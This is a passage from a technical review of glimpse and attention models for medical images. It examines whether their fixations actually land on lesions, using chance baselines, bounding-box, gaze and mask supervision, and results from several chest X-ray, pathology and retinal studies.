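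A healthy film has no lesion to hit, so a hit rate covers only the diseased patients, although the healthy ones may be most of the data. The same limitation applies to any detection task, where *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* points out that true negatives are undefined. The healthy patients' paths are still useful, because if the model follows the same route on healthy films as on diseased ones, the lesions have little effect on its hits. Scoring healthy patients' paths against diseased patients' boxes measures this.

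### Lesion size and uncertainty

A single hit rate for lesions of all sizes combines very different tasks. The next table repeats the calculation for seven uniformly random glimpses and four box sizes. The largest box covers 8.2% of the film, the figure Qiu gives for the expert boxes in ChestX-ray14.

| Lesion box | Fixation in the box | Sharp patch touches | Wide patch touches |
|---|---|---|---|
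| 17 pixels (nodule of 15 mm) | 1% | 24% | 60% |
| 40 pixels (36 mm) | 5% | 35% | 71% |
| 90 pixels (mass of 8 cm) | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| 128 pixels (8.2% of the film) | 45% | 78% | 95% |

A model's hit rate could rise by 50 points between a dataset of nodules and one of large opacities without any improvement in its policy. Lesion size also affects diagnosis. Pesce and colleagues also trained a network that reads the whole film, and its accuracy was below 0.2 for lesions under 10 mm and rose steadily with size. Hit rates should therefore be reported separately for each size group, each with its own baseline. They should include patients whose lesions the model failed to diagnose, since excluding them would probably remove many of the small lesions.

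Each score also needs a confidence interval, calculated with patients as the unit. Two nodules on one film share the same glimpse path, so they aren't independent tests. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws patients at random with replacement, keeps each patient's lesions together, recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. It is better to bootstrap the difference between the model and its baseline, using the same patients for both, than to compute two separate intervals. Grouping by patient matters most when there are many lesions per image. Qiu's boxes number 984 on 880 images for ChestX-ray14 and 2,744 on 584 images for CheXlocalize.

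Small groups limit what such a table can show. Pesce and colleagues put a fifth of their annotated films, about 440, into the test set. If each film showed one lesion, a hit rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly ±5 percentage points over the whole set. If the lesions were divided by size into five groups of equal number, the interval for each group would be about ±10 points. A model that beat its baseline by eight points on the smallest nodules might therefore have done so by chance.

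## What models trained only on diagnosis labels look at

Researchers have trained glimpse models on diagnosis labels alone since 2017 for chest X-rays and since 2018 for tissue slides. They usually report that the glimpses land where a doctor would look, but they have seldom measured this. Pesce and colleagues did, and found a 55% hit rate without box training. In most other studies, the evidence is a few pictures that the reader has to compare with the pathology by eye.

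### Hearts and pacemakers

The first test on medical images used large, obvious targets. For *Learning what to look in chest X-rays* (2017), Ypsilantis and Montana collected 745,480 films from a London hospital and used a program to sort them by their written reports. They kept 57,595 normal films, 31,528 with an enlarged heart and 22,804 with a medical device such as a pacemaker. They trained one model to tell films with enlarged hearts from normal films, and another to tell films with devices from normal films. Each film measured 256 × 256 pixels, and each glimpse was two patches of different sizes around the same centre.

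The heart model classified 91.0% of its test films correctly, and the device model 90.6%. Always answering "normal" would score about 65% and 72%, if the test films had the same mix as the full collection. The best network that took the whole film as input scored 91.4% and 91.3%, but had about four times as many parameters as the glimpse models. The best whole-film network of the same size as the glimpse models scored 1.0 point lower than they did on hearts and 3.4 points lower on devices. The larger gap on devices may mean sharp patches help more with small objects.

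To see where the models looked, Ypsilantis and Montana divided the film into squares of 25 × 25 pixels and counted the visits to each square. Early in training, the device model's visits were scattered and its accuracy was low. Later it visited the lungs and spine most often, where most pacemakers and tubes are. The heart model's visits were concentrated over the heart. In the two sample paths shown for each task, the device paths move from the centre towards a pacemaker, and the heart paths reach the edges of the heart. Ypsilantis and Montana conclude that the heart model had learned to explore those edges because it needed them to judge the heart's size. Two paths can't show that the edges were necessary, and the study had no boxes drawn by experts to score the paths against.

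Reaching the right organ is much weaker evidence than reaching a lesion, partly because organs are larger. A box around a heart 13 cm wide has about 75 times the area of a box around a 15 mm nodule. The heart is also in nearly the same place on every film, and the first glimpse starts at the centre, on or beside it. A policy that stayed near the middle whatever the film showed would therefore produce a visit map centred on the heart too.

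The map can't rule out such a policy, because it adds up the visits over all patients. The squares are also coarse. If the film is 40 cm wide, each square is about 4 cm wide, which is wider than the largest nodule.

An organ can also contain several signs that predict the same label. Pacemaker leads usually end inside the heart, and many patients with enlarged hearts have a pacemaker, so a glimpse at the heart might detect a lead instead of the heart's outline. To diagnose an enlarged heart, radiologists compare its width with the width of the chest, so a model using the same method would also need to find the edges of the rib cage.

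The visit maps show that the models did not aim most of their glimpses at the corners of the film, where hospitals often place lettering and side markers. This makes it less likely that the models relied on those markings as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they can find a small abnormality.

### Tumours on tissue slides

Tissue slides are a harder test of search because a tumour can be anywhere on the slide and the tissue has no standard orientation, so a model can't do well by learning to look in the same place every time.

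In 2018, researchers tested a glimpse model on Camelyon16, a public collection of 400 lymph-node slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. They trained it on 270 slides and tested it on the other 130, using only each slide's label. After removing the empty background, they cut the tissue into tiles of 5,000 × 5,000 pixels, about 14 per slide. The model starts with a coarse view of a whole tile, then chooses where to look next and how far to zoom in. It samples each glimpse through a grid of blurring filters that can shift and stretch smoothly, so the model can learn where to look through ordinary backpropagation. A slide's score is the average of its tiles' scores.

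With only the usual classification loss, the model reached an AUC of 68% with one glimpse per tile, 85% with three and 83% with five. The researchers then added a patch-level loss, which trains the model to predict the slide's label from each glimpse separately. With three glimpses, recall (the share of cancerous slides that the model detects) rose from 64% to 78%. The researchers took this as a sign that attention had improved on the cancerous slides. But the patch-level loss also trains the network that processes the patches, so recall could rise without any glimpse moving closer to a tumour.

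The researchers also noticed that the coarse view made the model look elsewhere less, because that view was often enough for the simple cases. Ba and colleagues had warned about this shortcut. Tumour size helps explain it, since the coarse view is likely to show the large tumours but miss the smallest. At the magnification used, a pixel covers roughly half a micrometre, so a tile is about 2.5 mm wide. A macro-metastasis measures more than 2 mm and can fill most of a tile. A micro-metastasis measures between 0.2 and 2 mm, and the smallest would cover about 0.6% of the tile.

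To make the model explore, the researchers added two more terms to the loss. One favours glimpses that give the correct label a higher probability than the earlier glimpses did on average. The other penalises short moves between consecutive fixations:

exp(−|lₜ − lₜ₊₁|)

This penalty is 1 if the model stays where it is and approaches 0 as it moves further away. Its weight falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the model explores at first and can settle later. Neither term uses the position of the tumour. Together they cut training time by about 15% and improved the results somewhat. The final AUC was about one point below the Camelyon16 challenge winner's, although the model used only 14 to 70 glimpses per slide.

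Camelyon16 includes expert outlines of the tumours. The researchers printed these outlines beside the model's glimpses for a few slides and judged by eye that the glimpses matched the tumours. They could have used the outlines to calculate a hit rate, but the result would have depended heavily on what counted as a hit. The coarse view covers the whole tile, so if any overlap counts, every tumour is a hit. Even without the coarse view, the model spreads its glimpses over the whole slide because every tile gets some, so a macro-metastasis that extends across several tiles is hard to miss. A useful hit rate would count only close-up glimpses and report micro-metastases separately.

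In one of the slides shown in the paper, the model looked at a micro-metastasis but still misclassified the slide. Averaging the tile probabilities may explain the error. If one of 14 tiles gets a cancer probability of 0.95 and the other 13 get 0.10, the average is 0.16, so the model would classify the slide as healthy even though it had found the tumour. The researchers similarly suggested that the many glimpses without cancer dilute the few with it, and they proposed a better way of combining them. A doctor who saw only the path of glimpses could use it to find the tumour but might wrongly assume that the model had reported it.

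In *Look, Investigate, and Classify*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) made a similar claim about location with less evidence. They used BreakHis, which contains 7,909 microscope images of benign and malignant breast tumours from 82 patients. Their model looks at five patches of 112 × 112 pixels, by their count about 15% of the image, and its accuracy was 95.4% to 97.5%, depending on the magnification. They write that the model finds the regions most related to the abnormality, but they show only one example and don't compare the patches with expert marks. All the images show tumour tissue, so a randomly placed patch may well show the tumour too.

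Xu and colleagues' main control experiment doesn't test the claim either. They removed the part of the network that highlights features within each patch, and accuracy fell by about ten points. This changed how the model processes a patch, not how it chooses one. To test the choice, they would need to keep the patch-processing part of the network and replace the learned locations with random ones.

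### Learned places compared with random ones

*Learning Where to See* (Qaiser and Rajpoot, 2019) ran this comparison on a different task, HER2 scoring. HER2 is a protein that drives the growth of some breast cancers. Pathologists stain the tissue for it and give a score of 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+, based on how many tumour cells have stained membranes and how strong the staining is. The score helps decide who gets drugs that target HER2. The training set had 52 cases, each with a score for the whole slide but no record of which regions the pathologists had used.

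The model works on tiles about 0.47 mm wide and chooses six places in each. At each place it takes two patches of 128 × 128 pixels, one at twice the magnification of the other. A context view, shrunk by a factor of 16, helps it choose the next place. Qaiser and Rajpoot added a penalty for large errors in the score, such as giving a 3+ tile a 0, and another for choosing places that overlap. They then trained two versions that picked places at random, one from anywhere in the tile and the other only from within stained tissue. Both used the penalty for large errors but not the one for overlap.

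| How the model chose its places | Accuracy on tiles |
|---|---|
| Learned, without the context view | 65.2% |
| Learned, no penalties | 73.3% |
| Random, anywhere in the tile | 74.3% |
| Learned, penalty for large errors | 75.3% |
| Random, within stained tissue | 76.4% |
| Learned, both penalties | 79.4% |

With the same penalty for errors, the learned policy did one point better than looking at random places and about one point worse than the simple rule of looking at stained tissue. It did better than both only when the researchers also discouraged overlapping patches. Without the context view, it did much worse than random. The full model was less accurate than random stained patches on tiles scored 2+ (66.1% against 67.7%) and 3+ (83.7% against 87.4%), and its overall advantage came from tiles with the two lowest scores. These figures come from cross-validation on 52 cases, so a difference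 of a few points may not hold for new patients.

Random patches do well on this task partly because HER2 staining can extend through much of a tumour, so six of them often include some staining. But most random patches would miss a single nodule on a chest X-ray. The same comparison would work just as well for nodules, and a policy that searched for them should beat random selection by a wide margin.

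On the contest's test set, the model scored 26 of 28 slides correctly. That is well above its accuracy on tiles, because a slide's score is the most common score among its tiles, so scattered errors don't change it. Qaiser and Rajpoot acknowledge that the model sometimes chooses regions that don't appear relevant to the diagnosis, such as non-invasive tumour. They suggest that future work compare its choices with those of experts.

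The advantage of a learned policy over random glimpses can shrink as the number of glimpses grows. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* compares the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a classifier that received only the patches. With one patch, accuracy was 73.5% for random locations and 78.2% for learned ones. With four, it was 79.4% and 81.8%. The gap narrowed from 4.7 points to 2.4 because random patches cover more of the image as their number grows. A model that takes many large glimpses can therefore be accurate with a poor policy, so a fair test of the policy would use few glimpses or small ones.

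Broad, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Object-based feedback attention in convolutional neural networks improves tumour detection*, had a pathologist check where their model ended up looking. The model moves a 224 × 224 pixel window over a slide of bowel cancer, each time centring it on the spot the network responded to most. Its training labels name which of nine tissue types is at the centre of each patch, so they contain more information about position than a whole-slide diagnosis. After the model had made eight moves on each of 400 images, the pathologist labelled the tissue at the final position without regard to the original label.

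The pathologist found tumour at 266 of the 400 positions, and the model agreed on 248 (93%). Broad and colleagues note that this is higher than the usual agreement between pathologists, which they put at 85%. However, the 93% covers only positions that the pathologist called tumour, so a model that always answered "tumour" would score 100%. Over all 400 positions, the model agreed on 313 (78%), including only 4 of the 28 that the pathologist considered uninformative.

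The 266, a hit rate of two thirds, means little unless we know how many of the windows were on tumour before they moved, or would have been after eight random moves. Broad and colleagues did use random moves as a control for accuracy, and the guided moves gave significantly better classifications. This is some evidence that the model's choice of where to look helps it classify tissue correctly. In two of the printed examples, the window starts on dead tissue or the hollow inside a gland, moves to nearby tumour, and the model's answer changes to "tumour". That is useful for finding cancer, but the final answer no longer describes the place where the window started.

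### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

AdaptiveNN, published in 2025, combines glimpses with much larger modern networks. Its developers tested it on about 30,000 chest X-rays from a public pneumonia dataset released by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Eighteen radiologists had drawn boxes around the cloudy areas that suggest pneumonia, but the developers trained the model only on whether each film showed the disease. They used 85% of the films for training and the rest for validation.

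AdaptiveNN had a significantly higher AUC than a conventional network that processed the whole film (P < 0.0001). The test compared five training runs of each model, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in training. The test doesn't show how much the difference would vary with another group of patients.

The AUC also doesn't show how much the fixations contributed, because the classifier also uses AdaptiveNN's low-resolution glance at the whole film. The model converts this glance into a grid of features. Each fixation then adds finer detail to the part of the grid around it, and the final layers read the entire grid. The model could therefore base its answer on pneumonia that every fixation missed.

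The developers state that the fixations align closely with the radiologists' boxes. They support this with example films that show both, but they give no hit rate or chance baseline for the X-rays. They did use a random baseline when they compared fixations on photographs with human gaze. In that test, AdaptiveNN also did far better than locations taken from heatmaps. They could have made a similar comparison for pneumonia using only the radiologists' boxes, which they already had, and some random paths.

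A rough calculation suggests that patches placed at random would often overlap an expert's box. One version of AdaptiveNN for photographs takes patches of 112 × 112 pixels from images of 288 × 288. Suppose the X-ray model kept these proportions and an expert's box is a square covering 8.2% of the film, the figure Qiu gives for ChestX-ray14. Ignoring the edges of the film, one random patch would touch the box 46% of the time, and at least one of three would touch it 84% of the time. If the centre of the patch had to lie inside the box, these figures would fall to 8% and 23%. A few films in which a patch overlaps the expert's box are therefore weak evidence that the model searches for lesions, especially if the developers chose which films to print.

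The same paper includes a more demanding, non-medical search test. The developers scattered 6 to 10 different handwritten digits over a black 224 × 224 pixel image and asked the model to locate particular ones. An attempt succeeded only if the model found every requested digit. They also trained the 2014 designs of Mnih and colleagues and of Ba and colleagues, using networks of about the same size and the same tuning procedure.

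| Digits to find | Mnih and colleagues' design | Ba and colleagues' design | AdaptiveNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| 2 | not reported | 19.6% | 93.3% |
| 3 | not reported | 19.1% | 90.7% |
| 5 | not reported | 18.9% | 87.0% |

The older designs failed about four times out of five even with a single target. The digits weren't especially small, at 28 pixels wide, or an eighth of the image's width, which would be 5 cm on a chest film 40 cm wide. Ypsilantis and Montana built on Mnih and colleagues' design, as did Pesce and colleagues. A model of this kind can evidently classify enlarged hearts well, but that task requires hardly any searching. The digit results give some reason to doubt that it would find small nodules reliably, although AdaptiveNN's developers ran the older models themselves, and Mnih and colleagues had more success on simpler images with a single digit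 among fragments.

AdaptiveNN's success rate was about 90%, but the task was to report where the requested digits were, so its training labels contained their positions. The nearest equivalent on a chest film would be a radiologist's box around each lesion. Training also penalized all three models whenever a fixation landed on only black background. AdaptiveNN's result is therefore not evidence that diagnosis labels are enough to teach search.

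## What changes when bounding boxes are used in training

Pesce and colleagues trained the same glimpse model without lesion positions (the recurrent attention model, or RAM) and with some of them (RAM with annotation feedback, or RAMAF). This is the most direct test of what boxes add. Both versions used the same 430,067 London chest films and labels based on reports. RAMAF also received an extra reward when its glimpses fell inside boxes that a radiologist had drawn around 3,253 lesions on 2,196 of the films. About 440 of the films with boxes went into the test set, which left roughly 1,760 for training.

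### A bonus for looking inside the box

On a film with boxes, a path of T glimpses earns

R = r + (1/T) Σ Iₜ

Here r is 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Iₜ is 2 if the fixation at step t lies inside a box and 0 if it doesn't. On all other films, the reward is r alone. With seven glimpses, each fixation inside a box adds 2/7, or about 0.29, to the reward.

| Diagnosis | Fixations inside a box | Reward |
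|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 4 | 1.14 |
| Right | 1 | 1.29 |
| Right | 4 | 2.14 |

A wrong diagnosis with four fixations on the lesion therefore receives a higher reward than a right one with none. The reward trains only the location policy, so it doesn't teach the classifier to misread lesions. The classifier learns from cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability it gives to the correct label shrinks. After such a wrong diagnosis, REINFORCE makes the path more likely, while cross-entropy still corrects the classifier. The boxes can improve the diagnosis only indirectly, by changing which patches the classifier receives.

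The bonus does fix one weakness of training on labels alone. Once a model classifies most films correctly, a correct answer hardly changes the policy, because R − b is only 0.1 with a baseline of 0.9. A single fixation inside a box raises R − b to 0.39, so the policy can keep learning where lesions are even when the classifier makes few mistakes.

The bounding-box reward still gives every sampled fixation on the path the same R − b, so a glimpse at a black corner gets the same bonus as a glimpse at the nodule. Pesce and colleagues could have credited each fixation with its own Iₜ, since the boxes show which fixations landed on a lesion.

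The bonus is also rare for small lesions. If the model used the usual coordinates, its sampled fixations scatter around the aimed point with a standard deviation of about 105 pixels. A policy aimed exactly at the middle of a 40-pixel box would land inside it on about 2% of samples, compared with 11% for a 90-pixel box. The model will almost never place four fixations inside a small nodule's box during training, so large masses must supply most of the bonus. To compensate for the shortage of boxes, Pesce and colleagues put between 5 and 20 films with boxes into each training batch of 40, although such films made up less than 2% of the lesion and normal films available for training.

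### Better aim, nearly the same diagnosis

The models had to distinguish films with lesions from normal films and, in a second task, from all other films, including those with fluid, collapsed lung and other abnormalities that can resemble or hide a lesion. Two radiologists had checked the labels of the test films.

| | RAM, no boxes | RAMAF, with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes reached by at least one glimpse | 55% | 82% |
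| **Lesion or normal:** accuracy | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| **Lesion or anything else:** accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Sensitivity is the share of lesion films that the model labels "lesion", and precision is the share of its "lesion" labels that are correct. The accuracy figures match the other columns only if they average the accuracy on lesion films and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing would score 0.50. RAMAF also learned about five times faster, judged by accuracy during training.

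The test set had roughly 650 lesions with boxes, so the 27-point rise in the share reached is far too large to be luck. It is less clear what the policy learned, because Pesce and colleagues don't state which window counts as reaching a lesion. For 40-pixel lesions, a central first glimpse and six random ones would score 31% with the sharp window and 65% with the wide one, so RAM's 55% could be well above chance or somewhat below it.

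The comparison between the two models is safer, because the same rule presumably applies to both. However, RAMAF may have gained its 27 points by learning little more than to stay within the lungs. Confining the six random glimpses to the lungs raises the chance level by 33 points for the sharp window and by 23 points for the wide one, and the observed gain lies between the two. This explanation fits the account by Pesce and colleagues, in which the bonus draws the model sooner to regions likely to contain a lesion, while RAM at first spends more time on irrelevant parts of the film. Scoring each path against another patient's boxes would show how much of the 82% depends on the individual film.

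Training with bounding boxes changed the diagnoses much less than it changed where the model looked. Sensitivity rose from 0.63 to 0.74, but false alarms also rose. Approximate counts can be calculated from the test set's 1,864 lesion films and 1,719 normal films. RAM recognised about 1,174 lesion films and raised false alarms on about 331 normal ones, while RAMAF recognised about 1,379 and raised about 485 false alarms. RAMAF therefore found about 205 more lesion films but raised about 154 more false alarms, which suggests that it mainly became more likely to label any film "lesion".

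The standard measure d′ separates a model's readiness to answer "lesion" from its ability to tell the two classes apart. It is the distance between the classes' average scores, in standard deviations, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. It is 1.20 for RAM and 1.22 for RAMAF, so lowering RAM's threshold for answering "lesion" would probably have given much the same result without any boxes. On the harder task, where a doctor would need more help, no result changed by more than a point.

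A little algebra shows how hard it is to tell from these figures whether reaching a lesion helps. Suppose that both models recognise a share *a* of the lesions they reach and a share *m* of those they miss, that each film has one lesion, and that the reported hit rates hold for both tasks. For lesions against normal films, this gives

0.55a + 0.45m = 0.63
0.82a + 0.18m = 0.74

and the solution is a = 0.81 and m = 0.41. Reaching a lesion would then double the chance of recognising it. But false alarms on normal films rose by nine points as well, and those films have no lesion to reach, so most of the eleven-point gain in sensitivity may have nothing to do with reaching lesions. For the harder task, both sums equal 0.52, so a and m are equal and reaching the lesion makes no difference at all.

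### Why better aim might not have helped

A weak encoder could explain the result. RAMAF encodes each patch with two convolutional layers of 16 feature maps each, which Pesce and colleagues first trained to reconstruct patches rather than to recognise disease. If this small network encodes a nodule and the end of a rib almost identically, a patch centred on the nodule is of little use to the classifier.

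Low resolution is another possible explanation. The original films measured 734 to 4,400 pixels a side, and reducing them to 448 pixels removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes a nodule from overlapping vessels. The extra hits may also have been poor views. Any overlap counts as a hit, so some of the newly reached boxes may have had only a corner in a patch.

Alternatively, the classifier may barely use the lesion information in the glimpses. It could rely on signs spread across the film, such as the general look of a smoker's lungs, in which case a glimpse of any patch of lung would work nearly as well as a glimpse of the nodule.

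Neither low resolution nor noisy labels can be the whole explanation, because Pesce and colleagues trained another model on the same 448-pixel films and labels, and it did much better. The study can't show whether the encoder is weak or the classifier ignores the glimpses, since in both cases the answer barely changes when a patch lands on the lesion. Giving both models a stronger encoder would test the first explanation. Intervention tests, which change the lesion or the glimpse and measure the effect on the answer, would test the second. Even a breakdown of RAMAF's correct answers by whether its path had reached the lesion would have helped.

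### The same boxes in a model that reads the whole film

The better model is CONAF, a convolutional network with soft attention. It reduces the film to a grid of 28 × 28 cells, each 16 pixels wide, so a 15 mm nodule fills about one cell. One branch of the network classifies the film from this grid. Another gives each cell a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a lesion. On films with boxes, training compares these scores with a target map z, which is highest at the centre of each box and fades towards its edges, because lesions are rounder than the boxes around them. The total loss is

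H = 10 H_c + 0.1 H_l

where H_c is the cross-entropy of the diagnosis and H_l measures the error in location. To compute H_l, the training program takes the squared error in each cell and divides it by 1.1 − z. The divisor is 0.1 at the centre of a lesion and 1.1 on the background, so errors on the lesion weigh far more. Without this, a map of zeros would score well, since lesions cover so little of the film.

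CONAF's location error trains the layers that both branches share, so the classifier can directly use the lesion features those layers learn from the boxes. RAMAF uses the boxes only to learn where to look.

Pesce and colleagues compared CONAF with two whole-film networks trained only on labels and with detectors that learn from boxes, such as OverFeat. They counted a lesion as located if a predicted box overlapped the expert's box by at least 25%. The glimpse models don't predict boxes, so they have no score on this measure.

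| Model | Accuracy, lesion or normal | Accuracy, lesion or anything else | Lesions located, first task | Lesions located, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 0.72 | 0.61 | – | – |
| RAMAF | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | – |
| OverFeat | 0.75 | 0.64 | 35% | 37% |
| Label-only network with adaptation layers | 0.81 | 0.61 | 57% | 2% |
| Label-only network with class activation maps | 0.81 | 0.72 | 49% | 34% |
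| CONAF | 0.85 | 0.76 | 74% | 65% |

CONAF was the most accurate on both tasks, four points ahead of the best network without boxes. Pesce and colleagues report no version of CONAF trained without boxes, so some of that lead may come from its design. On the harder task, CONAF had higher sensitivity than the network with class activation maps (0.74 compared with 0.53) but lower precision (0.60 compared with 0.74), so part of its advantage may also come from a greater tendency to classify images as containing lesions.

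CONAF's localisation is less precise than the 74% suggests, because only 21% of its predicted boxes were correct. That works out at roughly five predictions per film if the scoring covered only films with expert boxes. This is not far from RAMAF's seven glimpses, although CONAF was scored under a stricter rule.

On the harder task, the network with adaptation layers located only 2% of lesions, yet its accuracy was 0.61, the same as that of both glimpse models. Either its heatmap failed to show what the network was using, or a network can reach that accuracy with hardly any information from the lesions. If the second is true, RAMAF's accuracy of 0.61 is no evidence that its better localization of lesions influenced its diagnoses.

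### Good glimpses without an expert

Bounding boxes are expensive to produce, and they mark where the disease is, which may not be the most useful location for a particular network to classify it. Harvey and colleagues instead computed good places to look, choosing each glimpse to minimize uncertainty about the label. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one label is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Using these glimpses to train a model on face images reduced the number of training steps to about a seventh of the usual number.

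To pick the next place, the program searches 1.5 million computer-generated images for ones that match the glimpses so far. The matches stand in for what the rest of the picture might contain. For each possible place, the program cuts the patch from every matching image, uses a separate network to compute the label probabilities, and averages their entropy. The place with the lowest average becomes the next glimpse. The location network then learns to imitate the resulting glimpse sequences, so it no longer depends on trial and error alone. The search took about ten days on a graphics processor for each facial attribute.

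Harvey and colleagues also tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, and included sequences based on human knowledge of birds: beak, eye, forehead, belly, feet.

| Training | Steps needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 11,600 | 56.3% |
| Hand-made sequences | 960 | 52.0% |
| Computed sequences | 640 | 55.4% |

Both kinds of sequence made learning much faster, but neither improved the final accuracy. RAMAF shows the same pattern, with learning five times faster and almost no gain in accuracy. The model trained on labels alone eventually overtook the one trained with computed sequences, perhaps because the computed locations are only approximately the best and keep biasing the policy slightly.

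The hand-made sequences did worst, although they listed only sensible places to look on a bird. An expert's box is similar in that it also records where a person finds the evidence. The comparison is limited, though, because a bird can be recognised from many parts, while a lone nodule may be the only sign of disease on a film. Computed sequences have the opposite weakness because, like the reward for a correct label, they favour whatever predicts the label, even if that is a pacemaker rather than the lesion.

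### Radiologists' gaze

Eye-tracking can record where radiologists look during their ordinary work, which costs less than asking them to draw boxes. In *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 studies that combine such recordings with neural networks. Most of the results they describe are improvements, though some are small. In one study of knee X-rays, using predicted gaze to prepare the training images raised accuracy from 55.3% to 58.8%. The studies differed too much in task, data and method for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

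Some methods use gaze in training but don't need it to read new films. *Follow My Eye* (2022) describes a penalty for differences between a network's heatmap and a radiologist's gaze. Adding just 100 gaze maps improved classification with all three networks tested. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings of radiologists' gaze and spoken comments to train a network to connect each comment with the part of the film being viewed. The model outperformed earlier ones at several tasks, but it also used patients' histories and a new way of matching films to reports, so its overall gains don't isolate the effect of gaze.

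In *FixationFormer*, Beckmann and Risse (2026) gave the network both the film and the gaze path as inputs, using three public datasets, so the path's own contribution can be measured.

| Input | Heart failure, pneumonia or normal | Pneumothorax or not | Mixed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze path only | 60.0% | 79.2% | 50.6% |
| Film only | 81.5% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
| Film and gaze path | 84.1% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

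A network given where the radiologist had looked and for how long, but not the film, gave the correct diagnosis 60.0% of the time. Guessing would score 33%, because the three classes are equally common. On pneumothorax, the gaze path did not help, and the network scored 79.2% by always giving the more common answer. Adding gaze to the film improved accuracy on two of the three collections.

A glimpse path that contains information about the diagnosis helps the network classify accurately, but it is harder to use as an explanation. Even when the network is right and its path crosses the lesion, the radiologist who drew the bounding box found the lesion, not the network.

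Beckmann and Risse also give a reason to be cautious about earlier gains from gaze. A previous method had a reported accuracy of 83.2% on the first collection, but its developers had used the test films to decide when to stop training. Beckmann and Risse closely reproduced that figure and found that accuracy fell to 71.0% when they used separate films to choose the stopping point.

### Lesion masks on the retina

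Masks mark a lesion pixel by pixel. In a November 2026 study, *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh tested masks with a comparison much like that of RAM and RAMAF. They trained a soft-attention model on photographs of the retina to detect four signs of diabetic eye disease: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, hard exudates (pale deposits) and soft exudates (pale swellings). For each sign, the model spreads attention over a 32 × 32 grid and classifies the weighted average of the cells.

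The loss has two parts:

L = L_class + 0.3 L_loc

The second part compares the attention aᵢ in each cell with mᵢ, the share of the lesion mask in that cell, by summing mᵢ ln(mᵢ / aᵢ) over all cells. The sum is zero when the attention matches the mask exactly. Alghamdi and colleagues trained the model four times with this part and four times without it, and tested the model on images from the DDR and TJDR collections.

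| | Without mask loss | With mask loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score, DDR | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| Detection score, TJDR | 0.855 | 0.878 |
| Attention that falls inside the retina | 69–84% | 99% |
| Chance that a lesion pixel gets more attention than another retinal pixel | 75–93% | 95–99.6% |
| Fall in the lesion's probability during deletion | 0.03–0.27 | 0.16–0.37 |

The detection score is average precision, averaged over the four signs, and the ranges cover the four signs in both collections. As with RAMAF, the aim improved a lot and detection only slightly. The one clear exception was haemorrhages on TJDR, where the AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.925.

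The last row comes from a deletion test, which replaces the most-attended pixels step by step and tracks the model's output. The output fell further in the model with mask training, so its map was a better guide to the pixels that mattered. This doesn't prove that mask training made the model rely more on lesions. The version without it may have relied on them just as much while its map highlighted other pixels, so that the test deleted the wrong ones. Deleting the same expert-marked pixels in both versions would settle whether their reliance on lesions differs.

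Alghamdi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the classification loss shapes the prediction while the mask loss shapes the explanation. This separation is possible because the model's earlier layers mix information from the whole image into every cell. Without the mask loss, the model can find evidence of a haemorrhage in a cell far away from it. The researchers describe the maps as lesion-aligned evidence but do not call them causal explanations.

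A model's attention can locate lesions accurately even when the model classifies them poorly, as happened with microaneurysms on DDR. The attention ranked microaneurysm pixels above other retinal pixels 95% of the time, yet the AUC for detecting microaneurysms was 0.58, little better than guessing. Of the 101 DDR test images without microaneurysms, 100 contained haemorrhages, many of them small red dots of the same size and contrast. The AUC was low because the model couldn't distinguish these haemorrhages from microaneurysms, which ophthalmologists also can't do reliably without an injected dye.

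Mask training also drew attention to lookalikes. In images that contained other lesions but not the target lesion, 1.6% to 5.9% of the attention fell on them, compared with 0.2% to 2.3% without the mask loss. Detection didn't get worse in this study, but in a model with a weaker encoder this could produce false alarms, and it might explain some of RAMAF's false alarms.

When Alghamdi and colleagues removed the masks from half of the 832 training images but kept the labels, the model's aim and detection stayed almost the same. A hospital may therefore not need an expert to mark every image, although marking 416 is still a lot of work.

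### What agreement is worth once a model has trained for it

When a model learns only from labels, its fixations contain some information about what helped the classifier, because only correct diagnoses earned a reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model relying on lesions would fixate on 80% of them and a model relying on something else would fixate on 40%. Observing 80% would then be good evidence that the model relies on lesions. If training also rewarded fixations inside bounding boxes, both models could reach 80%, and the same observation would no longer distinguish them. RAMAF was rewarded directly for such fixations, so its 82% reveals little about how it reaches its diagnosis.

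Glimpse paths can still be informative when a model is trained with bounding boxes. The test films played no part in training, so if RAMAF's paths follow lesions from film to film, the model must have picked up signs of those lesions in its earlier glimpses or its wide windows. The classifier reads the same memory that directs the next glimpse, so information about the lesion would at least be available to the classifier. But this argument requires each patient's path to match their lesions better than another patient's path does, and nobody has shown this for RAMAF.

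The better argument for boxes is that they can stop a model from relying on shortcuts. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this by planting a shortcut in a set of pneumonia X-rays. Hospitals take chest X-rays with the beam entering from either the front or the back. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia X-rays came from one of these views, and in the test set the pattern was reversed. An ordinary network learned to recognize the view instead of the disease. Its AUC on the test set was 0.20, so it usually ranked healthy X-rays above diseased ones.

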